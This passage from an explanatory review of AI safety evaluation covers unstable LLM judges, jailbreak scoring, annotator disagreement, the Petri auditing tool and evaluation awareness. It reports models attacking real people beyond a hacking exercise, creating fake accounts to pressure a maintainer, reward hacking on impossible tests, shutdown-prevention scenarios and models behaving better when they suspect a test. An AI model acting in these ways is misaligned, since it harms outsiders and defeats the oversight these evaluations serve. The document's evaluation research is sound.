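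DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, with one tie. The order of the models in between depended on the prompt. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (13.8 against 10.1 percent) and a lower rate under another (15.0 against 16.8 percent). When Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests, the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 83.6 percent of the samples. MiniMax M2's position as the safest model is also less certain than it looks, because its order relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in 51.5 percent of the samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position is doubtful also because it was judging its own answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own text.

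The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 prompts, while no other category of harm varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could move the overall average by about 10 points, while the other six categories together could move it by less than 3. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that judges are unstable on copyright, where the definition of harm fits badly. It's unclear what "actionable information" would mean for a retold chapter, though the term makes sense for a weapon or a fraud.

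The rate for harassment didn't vary, because the judge never marked an answer to any of the 25 harassment requests as harmful. We can infer little from this about how the judge would treat a borderline insult.

Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that the prompts lead to different verdicts but not which prompt is most accurate. Zhang also used only one answer per request, so the results don't measure how much a model's answers to the same request vary. The judge produced unreadable verdicts in 4.6 percent of cases, which Zhang excluded. A check on whether this mattered is hard to interpret because its baseline doesn't match the main results. It gives GLM-5 a swing of 6.4 points instead of 18.6.

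The gap between the highest and lowest rates also tends to grow with the number of prompts, even if the judge is no less stable. If the rates followed a normal distribution, the range across 12 prompts would on average be nearly twice the range across three. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is better for comparing studies. For DeepSeek V3, it is about 9 points.

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. The average kappa between pairs of prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and GLM-5 gave the highest rates of the three judges. But GLM-5 had received all the third versions of the prompts, which also produced high rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

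### Judges that ignore the definition

A judge may not apply the definition in its prompt, even if that definition is made more precise. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges several definitions of "unsafe" and asked them to classify requests that people had already labelled. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm.

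The judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts on a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests to follow the new definitions, but on average they changed about 5 percent. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the researchers' standard one, which suggests that they were relying on an idea of harm from their training.

The researchers then kept the same rules but asked the judges to sort the requests into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. Most judges could also follow an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The failures therefore don't come mainly from an inability to understand instructions. But under the ball-sports rule, the Claude and Tiny Aya models misclassified 15 to 45 percent of the truly dangerous texts, apparently because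 they couldn't follow a rule that classed such texts as safe.

Together with Zhang's results, this is rather worrying, because judges changed their verdicts in response to wording that shouldn't have mattered and often kept them when the definition changed. This may be because training gives judges a firm concept of harm for subjects such as violence and a much vaguer one for copyright. But the two studies used different judges, and Alloula and colleagues mostly had theirs classify requests rather than answers.

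Judges also differ on whether professional advice is harmful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. The judges mostly agreed about the safety of answers to violent requests. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most answers as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That policy is defensible, but evaluators who choose Haiku as a judge may adopt it without knowing.

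GPT-4o mini gave every answer in the advice category the same safety verdict, in all six languages tested. Its verdicts were consistent, but they couldn't be used to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

### Eight evaluators and the same answers

Published studies often leave the definition of harm to whichever judge they use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 let an existing model decide what was harmful, and 23 gave no definition. To score answers, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators. Some papers combined several methods.

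The researchers then applied eight of these evaluators to identical answers. They attacked two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the 520 requests in AdvBench. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers to the GCG attack by hand and counted 48 successes. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, how many of those 48 successes each evaluator missed, and how many other answers it wrongly counted as successes.

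| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 |
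| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |

All eight evaluators rejected 918 answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. High overall agreement in such a test therefore mostly reflects refusals that are easy to recognize.

The human labels show almost no difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. A paper that relied on the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama 2 was more vulnerable, while one that relied on OpenAI Moderation could have concluded that Llama 3 was. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which were refusals. It checks only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a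 bomb.

Flagging a refusal as harmful is plainly an error, but some other disagreements come from different criteria. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what the request asked and whether its answer could cause harm. Their rule for the human labels depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal count as a success even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the text must be plausible enough to cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count.

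A judge that gives scores also needs a cutoff. One GPT-4o judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, but counting only a score of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent.

The choice of evaluator mattered less when the difference between attacks was large. The other attack alters a model's internal activity to disable its tendency to refuse. Its success rate ranged from 66 to 97 percent depending on the evaluator and the model, but it scored far above GCG with every evaluator.

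One person produced the human labels and may not have been able to tell whether some code would work or whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues therefore call the labels a reference point rather than the truth. But the contradictory results for the two Llama models don't depend on these labels, because both classifiers graded the same answers.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

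If the criterion is clear, evaluators can calculate how a judge's errors affect the result. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmful.

Among *n* answers, *a* × *n* are harmful, and the judge marks TPR × *a* × *n* of them. The other (1 − *a*) × *n* are harmless, and the judge marks FPR × (1 − *a*) × *n* of those. Adding the two numbers and dividing by *n* gives the rate that the evaluation will report on average:

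expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally unsafe models. Suppose each gives 100 answers, 50 of them harmful, so *a* = 0.5.

| | TPR | FPR | Harmful answers marked | Harmless answers marked | Reported rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.46 | 80 of 100 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.60 | 80 of 100 |

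The judge is 80 percent accurate on both models, yet model B appears much less safe. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove this systematic error.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order.

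False alarms distort the measured rate of harm most when harm is rare. If 2 percent of answers are harmful, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will flag 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7 percent, of all answers. That is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are harmless.

A judge's errors can also cancel out. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge with a scale but no criteria missed 16 harmful answers, a third of the total, and wrongly counted 16 others as harmful, so its overall rate was exactly right. A judge can therefore match the human rate in a validation sample while misclassifying many answers, and its rate may be wrong for another model where the errors don't cancel.

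Evaluators who know both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for model B. The correction works only if the evaluators have measured the error rates on each model's answers, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. It also becomes very imprecise when the TPR is close to the FPR, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates.

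### Attacks that fool the judge

A judge's error rate can change with the attack as well as the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four openly available models under five attacks and had people label 6,642 of them. Four published judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Some judges' scores barely distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, so a different cutoff wouldn't have solved the problem.

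To save work, the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the ordinary refusals that are easy to classify and left mostly difficult cases, so these results don't mean that judges do no better than chance on all answers. Of the flagged answers, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78 and 22 percent, but the counts show they are reversed, so about four in five flagged answers were false alarms.

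Some attacks try thousands of slightly altered requests, and the judge's false alarms accumulate, unintentionally inflating the success rate. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction.

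This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had passed. In the example above, the judge flagged 46 of model A's answers, 38 of them correctly. Multiplying 0.46 by 38/46 gives 0.38, which is below the true rate of 0.5. The corrected figures are likely to be too low, and the ranking of attacks could change again if the judge misses more harmful answers under some attacks than others.

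Using several judges doesn't reliably help. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. Judges with similar training may share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

### When people disagree

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but people disagree about harm too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by grading the user's request instead of the model's answer. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" without mentioning quotations used for teaching. Or annotators may understand the policy the same way but hold different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings, and clearer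 wording can fix ambiguity, but neither will make people's values agree. These causes overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

Even experts can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented mental health messages. They used the same instructions and rated eight aspects of safety and quality on five-point scales. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a statistic for which 1 is perfect and 0.4 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where consistency would seem most important.

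Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on average. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third emphasised cultural background. The first might consider it responsible to tell someone to call a crisis line at once, while the second might expect this to end the conversation, so an average of their ratings would represent neither view.

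Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than error. The consistent gaps support this, but the interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Oesterling and colleagues point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may construct a reason afterwards. With only three psychiatrists, a clinical philosophy can't be distinguished from one person's habits. Asking each of them to rate some answers twice would have shown how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

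Larger groups of annotators give some idea of where people disagree. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harmfulness, such as a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm. Annotators will therefore agree closely on a benchmark made up of extreme cases, but that agreement won't carry over to borderline ones.

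Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and men and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal characteristics explained only about 2 percent of the variation, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of characteristics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item, where agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24) and demographic characteristics predicted the ratings poorly. Recruiting a demographically balanced group is sensible, but it won't capture most of the differences between individuals.

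A small but consistent difference between groups of raters can disappear from the final score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority voting can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. Suppose ten people rate 100 answers about a minority group. The three who belong to the group find all 100 harmful, and the other seven find none harmful. A majority vote gives a harmful-response rate of 0 percent. The average share of "harmful" votes is 30 percent, which shows that some raters objected, but it would be the same if three raters chosen at random objected to each answer. Only the individual ratings show that the same three people objected every time.

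### What human labels can repair

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels is still the best way to find the judge's errors. Zhou and colleagues tested reworded requests in English and Chinese and found a kappa of 0.86 between their judge and human labels. Agreement was also similar across wordings and languages, which matters more for their comparison because the judge's mistakes are then less likely to explain the differences they found.

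Agreement among people limits what a comparison between language-model judges and human annotators can establish. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that two such judges agreed with human annotators on models' final answers (average kappa 0.74) about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.68). The sample had 80 items, so this small difference doesn't show that the judges were better than people. The result suggests that replacing one annotator with a judge would make little difference to the level of agreement, whether or not the annotators' shared standard was good.

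Researchers also describe agreement between judges generously. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts on counselling conversations with those of two experts and reports "strong alignment" because they agreed in 78 to 87 percent of cases. But the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 to 0.39. The model recognised 92 to 95 percent of the answers that the experts considered harmful. Since overall agreement was lower, the model must have done worse on the answers they considered harmless. An evaluator who used it as a judge would probably overestimate how often counselling models cause harm.

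A random sample of answers may contain too few harmful ones to show how often a judge misses them. In the GCG experiment, 4.6 percent of the answers were harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about five. If the judge caught four of them, its true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent. Evaluators can label more of the answers that the judge flagged or that several judges disagreed about, and weight the results to represent the full set. They still need to label some answers that every judge passed, to find any harmful ones that all the judges missed.

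Collecting more labels doesn't settle what counts as harmful. If half of the annotators think a close retelling of a book chapter violates copyright and half don't, hiring more annotators will only measure that split more precisely. The evaluators have to choose a rule, or report separate rates for copied text and close retellings.

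## How the context of use and signs of testing change behaviour

Advice is harder to judge than copied text because the harm depends on who follows it, whereas evaluators can apply one rule for what counts as copying a novel, whoever the reader is. "Eat nothing before noon" is ordinary diet advice for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. A judge who knows about the insulin may reach a different verdict on the same answer, and a model that has this information may answer differently.

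The model's context is everything it receives before it answers: the system prompt, the tools it can use, the earlier turns of the conversation and any details about the user. The judge's context is the information the judge has about the situation, which may be more or less than the model had. Changing the model's context can alter its behaviour. If only the judge's context changes, the same behaviour may receive a different score.

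### The same answers scored with and without a user profile

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) first changed only the context given to the judge. They used a language model to turn Reddit posts asking for advice on health or money into general questions without personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

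OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It scored them once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile. The table shows the approximate average scores, where 5 means safe, 4 moderately safe and 3 somewhat unsafe.

| Client's vulnerability | Judge without profile | Judge with profile, health | Judge with profile, finance |
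|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

An average over all users could hide this gap. Suppose 60 percent of the people who ask a chatbot about their health have low vulnerability, 30 percent medium and 10 percent high, and the chatbot's answers to these groups score 5.5, 4 and 3. The average is 4.8, almost the same as the score without profiles, although one person in ten gets somewhat unsafe advice.

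The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human ratings, and they warn that the exact figures depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They see some evidence of reliability because the pattern appeared for all three models in both subjects. But o3 did all the scoring, so if it tends to mark an answer down whenever a profile lists hardships, that tendency would also appear in all six combinations. The researchers could test for this by giving o3 profiles with hardships that are irrelevant to the question.

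A second experiment added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. One version added the details in order of their importance for safe advice, as ranked by professionals. The other started with the details that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap between the scores with and without a profile. Evaluators who write realistic prompts therefore still have to decide which users they are judging the answers for, because people leave out facts that affect their safety.

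### How Petri builds a test

Five personal details are a small part of the context that a model may have in use. A model that works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools, may receive hundreds of messages and tool results. Researchers can't write all of that by hand for every test, so they have other models write it. Petri, a free program that Anthropic released in October 2025, works in this way:

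1. The user writes a scenario, which Petri calls a seed instruction. It might describe a bookkeeping assistant that comes across evidence that its employer is hiding losses.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the scenario into a system prompt, a set of tools and an opening message for the target model.
3. The target model replies or calls a tool, for example to open a mailbox. The mailbox doesn't exist, so the auditor makes up the emails.
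4. The auditor continues the conversation, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user, helping with misuse, or taking drastic steps that nobody asked for.

The user's choices at each step affect the risk profile. The table lists the choices behind the results in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes the January 2026 release.

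| Choice | Anthropic's choice | How it can affect the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 181, of which 70 were new | A behaviour gets a low score if few scenarios could provoke it |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each running every scenario once | A clumsy auditor may reveal the test or never create the intended temptation |
| Target's settings | No extended reasoning for Anthropic and OpenAI models | A model may act differently if it reasons first |
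| Judge | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Judges can differ on the same transcript |

This gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target model. The scores all come from the same 181 scenarios, so they contain less information than 1,086 independent tests would.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the share of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model lies in 20 percent of the situations that give it a reason to lie, and never in others. If 10 of 100 scenarios give it a reason, it lies in 2 percent of all scenarios. If 40 do, it lies in 8 percent. A second model that lies twice as often in such situations would have twice the rate on either set of scenarios, so the scores still show which model lies more, but they don't estimate how often users will encounter lies.

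Scenario writers also select scenarios that elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic recommends testing drafts on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, and dropping drafts that are unlikely to be informative. This makes the scenarios even less like ordinary use.

The length of a test can also affect its results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used its own version of Petri to test whether models would attack outsiders during a simulated hacking exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of space before reaching the planned limit on turns in 153 of 200 runs. Its measured attack rate of 8 percent might have been higher if those runs had continued.

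### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or written reasoning, or in neither. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the evaluation will make it look safer than it is.

The size of the bias depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much that changes its behaviour. Let *q* be the share of runs in which it recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the others. The evaluation will on average report

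measured rate = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it recognises a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it recognises the test in 60 percent of runs, the measured rate is 4.6 percent. If it recognises the test in only 30 percent, the measured rate rises to 7.3 percent, which is still below the 10 percent rate for runs where it does not recognise a test. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, recognising the test does not bias the result, however often it happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance".

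Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness from simulation awareness. A model with evaluation awareness realises that someone is testing its conduct, and may behave better than usual. Simulation awareness means recognising that the surroundings are artificial. If a model realises only that the website it is attacking is fake, it may do things it would not do to a real one, which makes the evaluation overestimate the risk.

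The rate of evaluation awareness is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the findings. A transcript counted if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this seemed to influence a real choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Awareness might have led the model to refuse an attack, or to go ahead with one because it believed nobody could get hurt.

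To find out how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour, evaluators can remove the signs of testing from a scenario, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Comparing the transcripts in which a model seemed to suspect a test with the rest isn't enough, because the strangest scenarios probably arouse the most suspicion and may also offer the strongest temptation to misbehave.

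### Making tests harder to recognise

Some signs of testing come from the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns contradictory results. Others come from the task itself. A scenario that tests whether a model would misuse confidential files has to give it confidential files, even if that looks suspicious. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the environmental signs and keep what each scenario needed.

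A classifier checked each message from the auditor before it reached the target model, and triggered a rewrite if the message seemed unrealistic. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand. They added specific names and places, removed statements implying that nobody was watching, made the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and moved them later.

The methods reduced evaluation awareness in most of the ten models tested. For Claude models, the median reduction was 37.2 percent with the classifier, 21.7 percent with the rewritten scenarios and 47.3 percent with both. These reductions are relative, so a fall from 40 to 21 percent of transcripts would count as a reduction of about 47 percent. They also cover only awareness that the models stated. Anthropic had revised the scenarios specifically to reduce such statements, and it has no concrete evidence of how much unstated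 awareness fell.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had requested, became less common in several. If models had been behaving well because they suspected a test, we would expect the opposite. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the drop was probably because opportunities to act now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed or ignored them. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that these models would show less initiative in real use.

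UK AISI also built a tool, based on Petri, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often with this tool than with the original Petri.

### A study of realism in coding tests

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the target model states. They gave a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, which would be about 50 percent if it couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

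The researchers tested reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which a model satisfies the check on its work without doing the work. In five scenarios, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program and told it not to change the program's tests. One test was impossible to pass, so the model could either admit failure or cheat. Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor and the judge of realism.

With ordinary Petri, the auditor had to invent the system prompt, the tools and the program's code. The average win rate was 4.6 percent, so the judge almost always recognised the audit. When the auditor could copy or adapt real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the win rate rose to 32.8 percent. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate didn't change significantly. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

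The study was too small to rule out a considerable effect of realism. There were 50 audits for each version of the auditor. If about half of them ended in cheating, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two versions would be about 20 percentage points, or more if audits of the same scenario tended to turn out alike. The judge also still recognised the audit in about two thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't in a test.

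The win rate also depends on the transcripts chosen for comparison and on which model is the judge. The comparison transcripts were 25 sessions from the first author's own coding work, which mostly involved less serious matters than an audit does, so a judge could score well by choosing the more alarming transcript. The models used as judges differed greatly in how well they could detect audits.

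Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Kissane and colleagues compared this audit with 30 real transcripts, which included harmful requests and conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations. Even with the real materials, the win rate was close to zero. A more detailed and plausible version of the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3 percent. The researchers also tried to make audits of ordinary chats more realistic, without success. Realistic surroundings seem to help when a coding agent is given a routine task, but they can't hide how unusual a situation like the shutdown scenario is.

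### Replaying an attack with different information

Experiments on realism change many details of a scenario at once, but UK AISI could change individual facts because it had a complete record of a real failure.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project into accepting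 it. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the full record of the task with a summary so the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

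The researchers ran 25 replays with no additions and 25 with each even number of additions from 2 to 16. The tool results came from a simulator, so no replay could affect anyone. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

Mythos 5's answers changed as expected. After about four additions, on average, it stated more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

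The ban stopped most of the attacks, although facts about the victim had stopped none. With only 25 replays, the true attack rate under the ban could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 percent. The researchers point out that a developer would usually put such a ban in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might have worked better than in a summary.

Mythos 5 would have looked far safer in a test that asked whether this attack was acceptable than in one that let it carry on with the task. Other models also showed a gap between their answers and their actions, though to a lesser degree. In the main comparison, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they stated, when asked, that a real person would suffer harm. The result also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three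 models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

The replays began after Mythos 5 had planned its attack and done much of the work. They are good evidence of how hard it was to make the model change course, but they don't show how often it would start such an attack if it had the same facts from the beginning. Believing they were in a simulation could also have made some models more willing to attack, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5 because it had already attacked real people.

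### Why newer models did better

Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it more often suspected its conduct was being tested, which may partly explain the result.

The same question arises in their larger Petri test, which used 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often.

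A new version of a model can appear safer only because it recognises tests more often. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 10 percent of runs when they do not recognise a test and in 1 percent when they do. If the older version recognises the test in 2 percent of runs and the newer one in 80 percent, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9.8 and 2.8 percent. The newer version looks more than three times as safe, although both misbehave equally often when they do not recognise a test.

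XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. UK AISI's researchers say only that their results can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require scenarios that the newer models recognise as tests less often, or a way to change the models' suspicion directly.

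A low rate can also result from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned such obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. It might have gone further in a scenario with fewer of them.

### Realism and rare but severe situations

For a given situation, a more realistic test is usually more valid. If evaluators want to know how a model behaves when it finds confidential files, believable files are better than obviously fake ones. But this rule can mislead evaluators when they choose which situations to test.

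Suppose a situation in which a model could do serious damage occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and the model fails in one out of five such situations. Evaluators who examine 10,000 randomly chosen real sessions have about a 90 percent chance of finding no such situation, so they would probably learn almost nothing about the danger even though their material is realistic. If they instead construct 200 versions of the situation, they can expect about 40 failures. They can then multiply the failure rate by the frequency of the situation to estimate two failures per million sessions.

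The constructed test may be biased. If the model recognises some of the scenarios as tests and so fails in only one case out of ten instead of two, the estimate is half of what it should be. That is still much more useful than no estimate. But the bias could be far worse if the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, because the constructed test would find no failures either.

Evaluators who select scenarios for their realism may also discard the cases they need. Kissane and colleagues compared transcripts from real users, and Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful conversations as the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A filter based on Sonnet's ratings would tend to remove harmful conversations and keep routine coding.

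Tests should perhaps not remove every reason for suspicion, because models sometimes suspect a test in real use too. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered harmful requests from real users, they stated in about 1 percent of cases that they might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar figure from OpenAI, which found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal use of a model. If a strange situation also makes a model suspicious in real use, a test should make it suspicious equally often. Nobody knows how often this happens in the rarest situations, and the rate may be well above 1 percent.

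The July exercise shows that a model can badly misjudge its situation. The internet and the maintainer were both real, yet Mythos 5 treated its victim as part of a simulation. When the researchers later asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files in their projects.

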